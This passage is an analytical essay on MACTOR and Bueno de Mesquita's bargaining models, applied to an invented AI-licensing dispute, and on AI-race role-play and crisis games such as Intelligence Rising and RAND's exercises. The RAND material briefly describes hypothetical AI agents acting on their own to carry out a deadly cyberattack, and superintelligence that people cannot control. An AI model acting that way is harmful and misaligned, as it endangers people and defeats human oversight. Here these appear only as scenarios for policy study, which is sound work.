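Even a map of ten actors contains more relationships than anyone can assess by eye. Influence that works through a third party is especially easy to miss. Two families of methods therefore turn experts' judgements about actors into numbers and calculate with them. MACTOR, from Michel Godet's French school of scenario planning, shows how much leverage each actor has and which actors might become allies or opponents. The bargaining models of the American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita also estimate what the actors will eventually decide.

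An invented case with three actors is small enough to work through by hand. Government A wants to require companies to get a licence before they begin the largest training runs. Developer B, which operates in A's territory, opposes the licence. Rival government C mildly supports it.

### How MACTOR measures influence

Experts begin with a square table that has a row and a column for every actor. They write each actor's aims in the cell where its own row and column cross, and use the other cells for what it could do to each of the others. Arcade and colleagues recommend interviews to fill the gaps, and have found that people rarely reveal their own strategy but talk more easily about everyone else's. They consider 10 to 20 actors a workable number.

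The experts then score each actor's direct influence on each of the others from 0 (none) to 4 (very strong).

| Direct influence | On A | On B | On C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | – | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Developer B | 2 | – | 1 | 3 |
| Government C | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |

Direct scores leave out pressure that passes through a third actor. Arcade and colleagues add it with the following formula, where *d* is a direct score and *k* stands for each possible intermediary:

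total influence of *i* on *j* = *dᵢⱼ* + Σₖ min(*dᵢₖ*, *dₖⱼ*)

Each indirect route counts for as much as its weaker link. For example, the developer (B) has a direct influence of only 1 on the rival government (C). But B influences its own government (A) by 2, and A influences C by 2, so the route through A adds 2, twice B's direct influence.

| Direct and indirect influence | On A | On B | On C | Influence total |
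|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | (4) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Developer B | 3 | (3) | 3 | 6 |
| Government C | 3 | 3 | (3) | 6 |
| Dependence total | 6 | 7 | 6 | |

The row totals show how much influence each actor exerts, and the column totals show how much it receives, called its dependence. Both leave out the figures in brackets, which represent influence that returns to the actor who exerted it. Counting indirect links narrows A's lead over the others from two points (5 against 3) to one (7 against 6).

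Indirect links can also change the ranking. Arcade and colleagues illustrate the method with air transport around Paris, using material from a 1978 study that looked ahead to 1990. Their simplified version has six actors, including the state, two kinds of airline and local residents' associations. The residents had the second-highest total influence because they could put pressure on the state, the most powerful actor. Charter airlines had very little influence, and by the end of 1989 an aviation magazine described Europe's charter companies as close to collapse. But this match is weak evidence for the method, because Godet developed MACTOR only in the late 1980s and the researchers redrew the table of strategies from memory.

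One weakness of the formula is that it counts routes through a third actor even if that actor would not cooperate. Half of B's total of 6 comes from routes through the two governments, which both support the licence and are unlikely to pass on B's objections. If analysts counted only routes through actors on the same side, B's total would fall to 3, while A would have 6 and C would have 5. MACTOR measures a general capacity to apply pressure, and an actor may be unable to use all of it on a particular governance proposal.

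### From influence to alliances

The next step combines influence and dependence into a power coefficient. An actor is in a weaker position if others can push back, so Arcade and colleagues correct for this twice. If *M* is an actor's influence total, *D* its dependence total and *L* the bracketed feedback, then

*r* = (*M* − *L*) / Σ*M* × *M* / (*M* + *D*)

where Σ*M* is the influence total of all the actors together. They then rescale the coefficients so that the average is 1.

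In the invented case, *M* − *L* is 3 for every actor, so the differences come only from dependence. A gets 1.08, C gets 1.00 and B, the most dependent, gets 0.92. These gaps are too small to support much of a conclusion. If analysts divided *M* − *L* by the actor's own influence total instead of everyone's, also a reasonable measure, C would come first with 1.05 and the other two would tie at 0.97. The coefficients in the Paris example range from 0.45 for the charter airlines to 1.38 for the state, and a gap that large is much less likely to be a product of the formula.

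Experts also record where each actor stands on each objective. They mark support as +1, opposition as −1 and neutrality as 0, then replace these marks with a scale from −4 to +4 that also reflects how much the objective matters to the actor. Suppose that on the licence A is at +2, B at −2 and C at +1. Weighting these positions by the influence totals gives

7 × 2 − 6 × 2 + 6 × 1 = +8.

This sum simplifies the full method, which weights each position by the power coefficient and then compares the actors in pairs. It gives a quick indication of which side has more influence behind it. With these influence totals, the result could lie anywhere between −76 and +76, so +8 is slightly in favour. The sum does not show whether the licence will pass, because it leaves out who has the authority to decide. A could impose a domestic licence on B by law even if C objected, but a treaty would fail without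 C's signature.

Comparing pairs is worthwhile when the actors disagree about several issues. Suppose A also wants stricter limits on advanced chip exports, and the actors' positions on this are +3 for A, −1 for B and −4 for C. For each pair, MACTOR averages the strength of the two actors' weighted positions and records whether they agree or disagree.

| Pair | Licence | Chip limits |
|---|---|---|
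| A and C | Agree (1.6) | Disagree (3.6) |
| A and B | Disagree (2.0) | Disagree (2.1) |
| B and C | Disagree (1.4) | Agree (2.5) |

C is A's only possible ally on the licence and its strongest opponent on chips. If A pursues both objectives, it may lose C's support for the licence and give C and B a reason to work together, a risk that an expert who scored only the licence would not have seen.

Arcade and colleagues draw a similar lesson for the Paris airport authority. It wanted more charter flights, but it also needed the scheduled airlines, which opposed them, to put pressure on the state. The researchers concluded that the authority should tone down its support for the charter companies because, they argued, a coherent strategy cannot rely on an actor's help on one issue while fighting it on another. Governments cooperate with and oppose the same actor more often than this rule suggests.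 For example, the US and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while opposing each other almost everywhere else.

Users of MACTOR should say which version they followed, because a different scale or coefficient can change the results. Arcade and colleagues describe six stages and say that other scoring categories would work too. Assontia Djoudji, Kolokosso à Bediang and Joël Begnikin (2022), in *The MACTOR Method for Analysing the Management Processes of Development Projects*, report that Godet's 2007 account has five steps and a 2021 account has seven. These differences in the number of steps are mostly a matter of presentation. Explanations of the name also differ. Arcade and colleagues give it as "Matrix of Alliances and Conflicts: Tactics, Objectives and Recommendations", while the 2022 review says it stands for actors, objectives and power relations.

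### Bueno de Mesquita's starting estimate

The bargaining models are meant to predict a decision. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes a model that Bueno de Mesquita first published in the 1980s and its more complicated successor. For the older model, experts supply three numbers for each actor: its salience, its capability, and its position. Capability is how much the actor could influence the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Position here means the outcome the actor is currently arguing for, on a scale that covers the possible decisions.

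Multiplying an actor's capability by salience gives the power the actor will use on the issue. *An introduction to the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB)* (Wise, Lester and Efird, 2015) calls this "exercised power". MACTOR has no separate number for salience, so B's −2 could mean moderate opposition to the licence or fierce opposition on an issue that matters little to B.

For the invented case, let 0 mean no licence at all and 100 the strictest possible one.

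| Actor | Capability | Salience | Exercised power | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 70 |
| Developer B | 80 | 0.9 | 72 | 20 |
| Government C | 90 | 0.5 | 45 | 50 |

B has the least capability but the most exercised power, because it cares so much more about the licence than the governments do.

There are two simple ways to estimate the outcome from this table. The weighted mean averages the positions according to exercised power:

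(60 × 70 + 72 × 20 + 45 × 50) / 177 = 44.6.

The weighted median is the position that would beat any alternative in a head-to-head vote if each actor's number of votes equaled its exercised power. Here it is 50, which is C's position. It would beat a proposal of 20 by 105 votes to 72 and a proposal of 70 by 117 to 60.

An actor that exaggerates its position can shift the weighted mean without moving the median. If A demanded 100 instead of 70, the mean would rise to 54.7, but the median would stay at 50 because A would still be on the same side of it. This is a practical advantage of the median because, as Wise and colleagues point out, an actor's declared position may not be sincere. The older bargaining model starts from the median, but Christopher Achen found that the mean predicted European Union decisions about as well as much more elaborate models.

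### Who challenges whom

After the starting estimate, the older model calculates how the actors will try to change one another's positions. It treats every pair as a separate contest in which each actor decides whether to challenge the other to accept its position. The target either gives in or resists, and the model uses the target's salience as the probability of resistance. If the target resists, the challenger's chance of winning depends on the exercised power of the two actors and of any third party that prefers one position to the other.

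*Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (Scholz, Calbert and Smith, 2011) reconstructs the whole calculation from publications spanning about thirty years, since none of Bueno de Mesquita's articles sets it all out. In this reconstruction, each actor's weight in a contest between two positions depends on the power it exercises and how much closer one position is to its own than the other.

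When A challenges B, A prefers its own position by 50 points, which gives its side 60 × 50 = 3,000. B prefers its own position, also by 50 points, which gives the other side 72 × 50 = 3,600. C is 20 points from A and 30 from B, so it favours A by 10 and adds 45 × 10 = 450 to A's side. A's chance of winning is therefore 3,450 out of 7,050, or 49%.

The calculation is simplest if the actors are neutral about risk and nobody changes position without being challenged. The expected gain from a challenge is then

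2*d* × [1 − 2*s*(1 − *P*)]

where *d* is the distance between the two positions as a share of the widest gap between any two actors, *s* is the target's salience and *P* is the challenger's chance of winning. The term *s*(1 − *P*) is the probability that the target resists and wins. A challenge is worthwhile whenever this is below 50%.

| Challenge | Chance of winning if the target resists | Chance that the target resists and wins | Expected gain |
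|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 49% | 46% | 0.16 |
| B to A | 51% | 29% | 0.83 |
| A to C | 34% | 33% | 0.27 |
| C to A | 66% | 20% | 0.47 |
| B to C | 41% | 30% | 0.49 |
| C to B | 59% | 37% | 0.32 |

All six challenges are worthwhile. B expects to gain more from each contest than its opponent does, largely because the governments care less and are more likely to give in. This plausibly describes how a determined company can wear down officials who have many other concerns.

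The model then estimates each actor's attitude to risk and repeats the calculation. If others would gain a lot by challenging an actor, the model assumes that the actor has chosen an exposed position and so must be willing to take risks. In the invented case, this makes A the boldest actor and B the most cautious. B then no longer gains by challenging A, but A still gains by challenging B. The single step of inferring character from position has reversed the direction of the pressure between them.

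Once the model has calculated both actors' expected gains for a pair, it classifies the contest. If both actors expect to gain, they come into conflict. If they agree that one of them has the advantage, the other compromises or gives in completely. If neither expects to gain, nothing changes. Each actor then chooses among the demands it faces, generally the one that requires the smallest move. The positions shift and another round begins.

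### The newer model

Bueno de Mesquita's newer model adds a fourth number, from 0 to 100, for how much an actor prefers reaching an agreement to holding its position. An actor at 0 refuses any compromise, and one at 100 would accept any result. This is useful for AI governance because two governments with the same position on a treaty might differ in how much they want a treaty at all.

Actors in this model are also unsure whether an opponent is a "hawk", which would rather coerce others than compromise, or a "dove", and whether it would retaliate or give in if coerced. Each actor starts with even odds on both questions and updates them as it sees how the other behaves. Every pair plays in both directions, so three actors play six games per round.

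The actors look only one round ahead, since nobody in a real negotiation knows how many rounds there will be. The model stops when it projects that another round would leave the actors worse off overall. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that this rule, like several others in the model, is arbitrary, and invites researchers to try alternatives.

### Whether the ratings are really quantities

Both methods do arithmetic with expert ratings, so they assume that the numbers represent amounts. Experts who give one actor a 2 and another a 1 may mean only that the first is more influential, but the formulas treat it as exactly twice as influential.

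Analysts can check how much this matters by changing the numbers while keeping their order. If they do this to the influence scores, the MACTOR total for the licence changes from +8 but stays positive. Whatever values they assign to "weak", "average" and "strong", A's influence total exceeds B's by the difference between "strong" and "average". A's support is as intense as B's opposition, and C is also in favour, so support outweighs opposition.

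The sign of the total does depend on how strongly B opposes the licence. If the experts had scored B at −3, the total would have been +2, and at −4 it would have been −4. Which side appears to have more weight therefore depends on whether the experts judge the company's opposition to be strong or very strong. Planners in this situation should go back to the experts and ask what the company would do in practice at each score, such as file a lawsuit or threaten to move abroad.

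The median of 50 in the bargaining example is more fragile. Changing the salience ratings to 0.3 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C preserves their original order but gives B more exercised power than both governments combined, which moves the median to 20. The result depends on whether B cares one and a half times or three times as much as A, and few experts could say which.

A weighted median can be sensitive to a small change in one expert rating. Scholz and colleagues use the real case of a negotiation among ten European countries over how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Before any bargaining, the published ratings give a weighted median of seven years. If an expert had rated the issue's salience to Britain at 94 out of 100 instead of 90, the median would have been ten years, while the weighted mean would have stayed at about 7.4.

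Bueno de Mesquita deals with uncertain ratings by running his models many times with slightly different inputs and reporting the range of results. This sensitivity analysis would reveal the problem with the British rating, but it would not show what the experts meant by 90. He also noticed that in a set of 162 European Union issues, experts had placed three quarters of the outcomes at multiples of ten, so their ratings were less precise than they looked.

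The position scale needs the same scrutiny. A delay can be measured in years, but the strictness of a licence has no natural unit. Someone has to decide whether a licence that covers only five companies belongs at 30 or 45, and an estimate of 44.6 may not correspond to any policy a government could enact. A proposal may also have several parts that do not vary together, such as how many companies need a licence and how severe the penalties are. Analysts can model each part separately, but they will then miss deals in which actors concede on one part to gain on another.

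### Divided actors and changing goals

Both methods treat each organisation in the table as if it were one person. Arcade and colleagues recognise the difficulty, noting that the French state in their example included a civil aviation directorate and a finance ministry with different aims, but they still treat it as a single actor.

Dividing an actor can change the answer even when its average position stays the same. Suppose Government A is really two equally powerful ministries, one that wants the strictest possible licence, at 100, and one that would settle for 40. Their average is still 70, so the weighted mean remains 44.6. But the weighted median falls from 50 to 40, because the moderate ministry is now in the middle. The division may also weaken both ministries, since each can block the other.

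Analysts can model the factions within a state instead of the state as a whole. *Analyzing Coalitions in China's Policy Formulation* (2016) uses a model similar to Bueno de Mesquita's to study coalitions among Chinese elites on the role of state-owned energy companies. Analysts could use the same approach to test the assumption that Beijing has a single position on AI, if they could learn enough about each faction.

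Assontia Djoudji and colleagues list among MACTOR's limitations its assumption that each actor behaves consistently with its objectives, which real actors sometimes fail to do. Like any actor map, the table also goes out of date when an actor's goals change.

In the older bargaining model, actors change their positions under pressure but keep the same underlying preferences. In the newer one, influence, salience and willingness to compromise can also change between rounds. KAPSARC's *Multidimensional Bargaining Using KTAB* (2015) describes an extension in which actors can also change one another's preferences. This matters for AI because many actors are still working out what they want. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth may come to see it mainly as a military threat, and persuading governments of such things is much of what AI companies and safety organisations do.

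The drawback of greater flexibility is that someone must write a rule for how preferences change. Experts have some basis for debating whether a company's salience is closer to 0.6 or 0.9, but much less for judging how far a failed negotiation would change it.

The newer bargaining model also assumes that all the actors know one another's capability, salience and position, and are uncertain only about matters such as whether an opponent is a hawk. Governments know far less about each other's AI projects. If C wrongly believes that A has a large secret lead, it may refuse a licence it would otherwise accept. To represent such mistakes, analysts would need a separate table for each actor's beliefs about the others.

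### Parts of the model that outsiders cannot check

MACTOR's formulas are public and simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. The bargaining models are harder to inspect. Scholz and colleagues cite a newspaper report that Bueno de Mesquita does not publish the code of the older model because his former company owns it. He has replied that his papers contain enough of the mathematics for others to build a close approximation of the model.

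Their reconstruction partly supports him. Using data from the car emissions case, they reproduced two of his published charts to the extent that every country fell in the correct quarter. A third chart, labelled as the Netherlands, did not match their results for that country but did match those for Luxembourg, so they concluded that it was mislabelled. They could not reproduce a different example he published in 1997.

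They also found that the results depended on a poorly justified number, the probability that an actor will stay where it is if nobody challenges it. Bueno de Mesquita has used both 1 and 0.5. In the emissions case, switching between them moved Greece and Belgium to different quarters of the chart. The choice matters just as much in the invented licence case, where A gains by challenging B if the probability is 1 but does better to wait if it is 0.5, because B may then drift towards the middle on its own.

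The median delay in the reconstructed model did not stabilize either. It was 8.4 years after the first round and 9.9 years after each of the next four, then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. A forecaster who stopped after the fifth round would have reported a delay two and a half years longer than one who stopped after the sixth. The weighted mean stayed between 7.3 and 7.6 years throughout. Errors in the reconstruction could explain some of the median's instability, but outsiders cannot check this without the original code.

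The lack of information about the interviews is a more serious gap. Scholz and colleagues note that Bueno de Mesquita has not described in the open literature how he collects and interprets the experts' answers. Choosing the actors and defining the scale may matter as much to a good forecast as the equations. If so, someone who copied the equations perfectly could still get much worse results.

Bueno de Mesquita has put versions of the newer model's software online, including one for students and academic researchers. His 2011 article explains the structure of the game but does not spell out the rules for changing the inputs between rounds, on the grounds that other people's rules would probably work as well. That is an odd reason to leave them out, since readers need to know his rules to compare others with them.

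Wise and colleagues describe an open alternative, the KAPSARC toolkit, from a Saudi energy research centre that has released the code for anyone to download and modify. The toolkit includes several ways of turning influence into votes, so users can see whether a forecast depends on that choice. A public body using such calculations to justify a decision on AI would have good reason to prefer this toolkit, because people who disagreed could rerun the analysis with their own ratings.

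### Use in AI governance

No published study appears to have applied MACTOR or Bueno de Mesquita's models to AI governance, though nothing in MACTOR prevents its use there. Assontia Djoudji and colleagues report that researchers have used MACTOR to study Tunisian universities, biofuels in West Africa and sporting events. *Analyser les Stratégies des Acteurs* (Fetoui, Frija and colleagues, 2020) recommends it for the governance of shared resources.

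Some applications may be unpublished. Arcade and colleagues say that recent studies of actors' strategies are nearly always confidential, because even the questions reveal something about the strategy of whoever commissioned them. A frontier developer that had scored its regulators' weaknesses would have strong reasons to keep the table private.

The closest published work uses other techniques. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models a regulator, a developer, users and a group of commentators who can pay to investigate the developer's claims. It uses game theory to study general patterns of behaviour and does not estimate the power of particular organisations. *GPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can forecast how stakeholders will respond to AI bills and whether the bills will pass. It covers real proposals, but the language models make the judgements that experts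 would make in MACTOR or a bargaining model.

The limits Bueno de Mesquita sets on his models suggest where they would suit AI policy. He designed them for disputes in which actors negotiate and can threaten one another. He does not expect them to work for outcomes determined by market forces alone, and considers them less suitable where the same actors meet repeatedly and trade favours across issues.

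The speed at which thousands of firms adopt AI is therefore a poor subject. A routine amendment to a European AI law is also a poor subject, because governments that negotiate with each other every month may concede on AI in return for a concession on farming. A dispute over how large a training run must be before it needs a licence fits much better, provided that the main actors can put real pressure on one another and will reach a single decision. The scale would also have a natural unit, since each position would be an amount of computing power.

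## Exercises in which experts play the actors

In a role-play exercise, people play the actors and make their decisions, whereas MACTOR and the bargaining models use fixed rules to predict what actors will do. A tabletop exercise is a short role-play in which a facilitator leads a group through a developing situation in a few hours. Both descend from the wargames that the Prussian military developed in the late 18th century to teach strategy.

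In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) explain that role play suits problems where the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact, nobody has a full list of the options, and large organisations may have to work together. It works best when planners expect conflict and large changes, because they could forecast small changes from past trends. AI governance meets all these conditions.

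### Turning an actor map into a game

Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, is a good example of how designers build these exercises. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* traces the game to a three-person role-play in 2017, "which did not end well". Shahar Avin, who works at CSER, a Cambridge centre, took part in that role-play. He and others later gave the game a structure with equivalents for most parts of an actor map.

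| Actor map | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|
| Actors | Four teams: the US and Chinese governments, and a large technology company from each country |
| Power | Scores for hard (military), soft and cyber power, a budget, and capacity for AI research |
| Goals | Conditions under which a team wins, and others under which everybody loses |
| Salience | Only two policy actions per turn, so each team must decide what matters most |

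Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, choose policy actions and divide their research effort among technologies. A policy action can be anything the players think of, from visas for AI researchers to a naval blockade. Teams commit to their choices without knowing the others', and can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then decides all the outcomes together, often with dice, and describes the new state of the world.

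The facilitator is a referee as well as a narrator. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may call for a dice roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent a lawsuit.

Avin and colleagues end the exercise with a debrief, in which they reveal any secrets and ask the players how well they met their goals, what surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with. If several experts object to the same ruling, the facilitator may have misunderstood how that part of the world works.

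In the early games, Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic, but suggested that about one in ten of their actions should be one they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. A player who always picks the most likely action will make a government more predictable than real governments are.

### Reactions, misreadings and coalitions

An actor map can show that one state is behind another in AI, but not how the weaker state will respond. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the second-place team attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced AI.

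Players also act on false beliefs, which actor maps seldom record. Teams often secretly stole one another's models or research. The victims planned several turns around a lead they no longer had, and found out late in the game that a rival had caught up.

Some coalitions would be hard to predict from the actors' separate positions. The American company often disagreed with its government about autonomous weapons, but in quite a few games it agreed to develop them in exchange for resources.

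### What happened in Intelligence Rising

By 2020, Avin and colleagues had run over 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants. In most of the early games, players could choose any role and do almost anything. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the US, China and the EU. The scenario ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income, and reports that somebody had built AGI, which sources gave a 25% to 75% chance of being safe.

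Few patterns emerged when players had so much freedom, but some appeared once the designers added more structure. In almost all of these games, players put everything they could spare into more advanced technology, even when earlier advances had proved risky. A good outcome often required cooperation on safety, which players found easier if they started early or faced a common threat, such as the aftermath of a major accident.

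*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers a later set of 43 games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its evidence is mainly what three facilitators remembered from almost 200 hours of play. They had filled in a report form after only 17 of the games. A fourth researcher, who was not a facilitator, gave each of them the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each facilitator then listed the main lessons, the recurring behaviour, and how their own views had changed, and the three worked together to sort their answers into groups.

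The facilitators seldom give counts and usually describe frequency with phrases such as "quite a few games". Some of the patterns also result partly from the games' rules.

| Recurring pattern | What the rules contributed |
|---|---|
| Governments react too late, and global stability falls | The designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early |
| China nationalises its companies more easily than the US does | American attempts have to pass extra checks |
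| States build up military and cyber power | A team can win through superior power |
| The Chinese government and company teams act as one | Nothing; players did this without instructions |
| No team delays deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns | Deployment can win the game, but facilitators offered the option to delay in almost every game |

The last two patterns are the most informative because the players could easily have done otherwise. The refusal to delay is especially surprising because many players already knew and cared about AI safety. In some games, however, players paused before anyone had built the most advanced systems, and this often prevented a catastrophe. It may be easier to agree to stop before anyone is close to winning. But players deciding whether to deploy also know the game is nearly over and they will not have to live with the result, so they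 may take more risks than a real chief executive would.

The rules also make it dangerous for several teams to succeed. Each team that builds the most advanced AI rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system prevents a good ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one developer, 64% with two and 51% with three. The rules assume that a safe system cannot restrain an unsafe one, a debatable claim about the technology that playing the game cannot test.

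Similar arithmetic applies to treaties. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. If each of four parties had an independent 80% chance of complying, at least one would defect 59% of the time. Frequent defections therefore show how fragile an agreement is when a single defector can ruin it, but not that most players were untrustworthy.

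Players tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the US. Partly because of this, the facilitators became more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race, provided that Western states kept their autonomy. This is a large change of mind to base on games in which mostly American and European players took the Chinese roles. The facilitators noticed that these players were less comfortable in those roles, and that a confident portrayal was not necessarily accurate.

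### RAND's crisis games

RAND's Infinite Potential series uses a shorter format in which all the players are on the same side. Typically, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In many of the games, they play senior members of the US National Security Council, while the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear a briefing and discuss what to recommend to the president. A second briefing then updates them on the situation, which has usually worsened.

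Nobody plays China or a frontier developer in these games, so the script fixes what both do. The format helps identify what officials would want to know and which powers they would lack, but it cannot show how a rival would respond to their decisions.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same crisis exercise. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and have spread around the world.

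The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- **China.** They would treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They might want a broad international coalition that included China.
- **AI agents.** They would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks.

China could therefore be an enemy or an essential partner, depending on a fact that the players did not yet know. An actor map with a single entry for US–China relations would hide this. The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

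The participants concluded that the government needed to identify attackers faster, which is unsurprising given that the attacker's identity was withheld in the scenario. The more useful finding is that their responses were incompatible. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, so that group's choices are weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

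Another report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks the US government for help. Players in all six runs had to respond without a reliable way to check the company's claim. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants on a pandemic that begins when someone accidentally releases a virus designed by AI.

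RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger over AI and leads to attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to separate protest from foreign interference quickly enough to act. They also concluded that the campaign's messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies. Nobody played the public, so this conclusion is evidence of what the players believed about public opinion, not of how the public would react.

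### Counting the RAND games

Another RAND report combines results from five scenarios, covering 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the scenarios concern energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The other three are called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that workers could lose their jobs faster than retraining schemes could help them. They also expected income tax revenue to fall just as demand for public spending rose, and worried that a few frontier developers might become powerful enough to resist oversight. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then reviewed the results for accuracy.

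Together, these reports cover between 30 and 52 different games. Both include the Business and Civil Society scenario and their dates overlap, so some games may appear in both. They could share at most 22, because at least four games in the five-scenario report must have used its other scenarios. A further RAND report, on 17 games played in Europe or with European scenarios from October 2025 to February 2026, may also overlap with the five-scenario report. If two reports include the same game, their agreement on a conclusion is not independent confirmation of it.

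RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate game that deals more directly with relations between states. Tsunami simulates how national leaders make decisions as AGI spreads through their societies and they face economic, military and cultural pressures. This is closer to what an actor map covers than a meeting of one country's officials is.

### The Ottawa workshop and the companies' own exercises

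Experts can also discuss the actors without playing them. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The roughly 30 participants included intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

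In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that the organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control, and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. From the resulting 30 combinations, they chose five that raised important and neglected security problems. Three of the five involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030. The organisers thought it highly unlikely that people could control superintelligence, but they included two futures in which people can because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

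In these scenarios, the main danger is war between actors if several control superintelligent systems, and tyranny if only one does. Merging all frontier developers into a single national project might therefore reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of tyranny.

The recommended responses in four of the five scenarios rely on coordinated regulation or international cooperation. People in a discussion can easily agree that governments should cooperate, because none of them has to give anything up. In Intelligence Rising, players who knew that cooperation would help everyone still found it hard to achieve. The Canadian organisers could have had some participants play the US government, the Chinese government and a leading developer, to see whether they would accept the recommendations.

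According to an October 2026 Axios story, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been privately rehearsing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

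The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. These exercises could therefore make the companies more powerful as well as better prepared. A company that has rehearsed the first week of a crisis and has a bill ready may have more influence than an actor map drawn before the crisis would suggest. Outsiders cannot check the companies' assumptions while the exercises remain private.

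### How much the games can support

The designers of Intelligence Rising set out to simulate conditions resembling a race, and the rules reward teams that win it. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) therefore overstated the case when it presented the game as validating the growing alarm about runaway competition in AI. *thoughts on ai safety megagame design* describes the choice of whether to include victory conditions in another game. Leaving them out felt more scientific to its author, but the game needed them to be satisfying to play.

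The players are not a representative group either. Intelligence Rising found its players largely by word of mouth, and many were already interested in AI risk. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK and seven in the US, and none of the in-person games were in China. RAND chose participants for their careers and knowledge, partly on the recommendation of people it had already invited. Recruiting this way makes sense for finding people who understand the problem, but those people may share blind spots.

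The facilitator's influence is harder to separate from the results. All three Intelligence Rising facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and co-wrote the paper about it. They also shared lessons between games, so the games are not 43 independent trials. Statisticians estimate the effect of this kind of grouping with the formula

effective number of games = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

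where *n* is the total number of games, *m* is the number each facilitator ran, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from who was in charge. Suppose three facilitators each ran 14 games and *ρ* was 0.3. Their 42 games would give only about as much information as nine independent ones. Even if the same three people ran thousands more, the figure would never exceed ten. Nobody has measured *ρ* for these games, but the example shows why new facilitators would be more valuable than more games.

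After each RAND run of the Robot Insurgency scenario, Smith and colleagues made small changes to sharpen the discussion. The changes probably made the later sessions more useful to the players, but they also make the runs harder to compare.

The designers acknowledge many of these limits. Rich Girven of RAND, who reported 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". That is a fair answer to anyone who wants probabilities from the games. But he also describes the games as a growing body of empirical evidence about how people reason about AGI policy, and their value as evidence depends heavily on whether the players think like the people who would be in charge.

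Avin and colleagues say they deliberately sped up AI progress in the game, partly because nobody could realistically play the politics of 2050. They also say they tell players about this bias in every debrief. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that the pace, which was faster than their own median estimates, proved surprisingly accurate. The game was less accurate about actors. It concentrated on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated start-ups as outside shocks, although start-ups went on to produce many of the leading systems.

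Gruetzemacher and colleagues also accept that their role in the game biases their conclusions, and want other teams to develop and run games so they can compare results. Until then, the games are better evidence that something could happen than of how often it would. A single session can reveal a reaction or an alliance that planners had overlooked and can add to their map. To learn whether a treaty with strict inspections would reduce cheating, designers would need to run the same game with and without inspections, assign facilitators at random, and repeat it with many groups of people, or with language models in their place.

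## Language models in place of expert panels

Unlike human players and facilitators, language models can play the same game hundreds of times at little cost. Researchers have also begun to use them for earlier steps of scenario planning. A model can rate determining factors, score how the factors affect one another, write the narratives and play the actors. Each task needs its own evidence that the model does it well, because a model that writes a convincing story about a Chinese export ban may still be bad at predicting what the Chinese government would do.

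### One model playing five experts

Ross and Ross automated almost the whole process and tried it on Germany's energy transition up to 2050. A single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts: in policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. For each item, the model wrote out every expert's position and reasons, had the experts challenge one another, and recorded one agreed answer. It worked in five phases:

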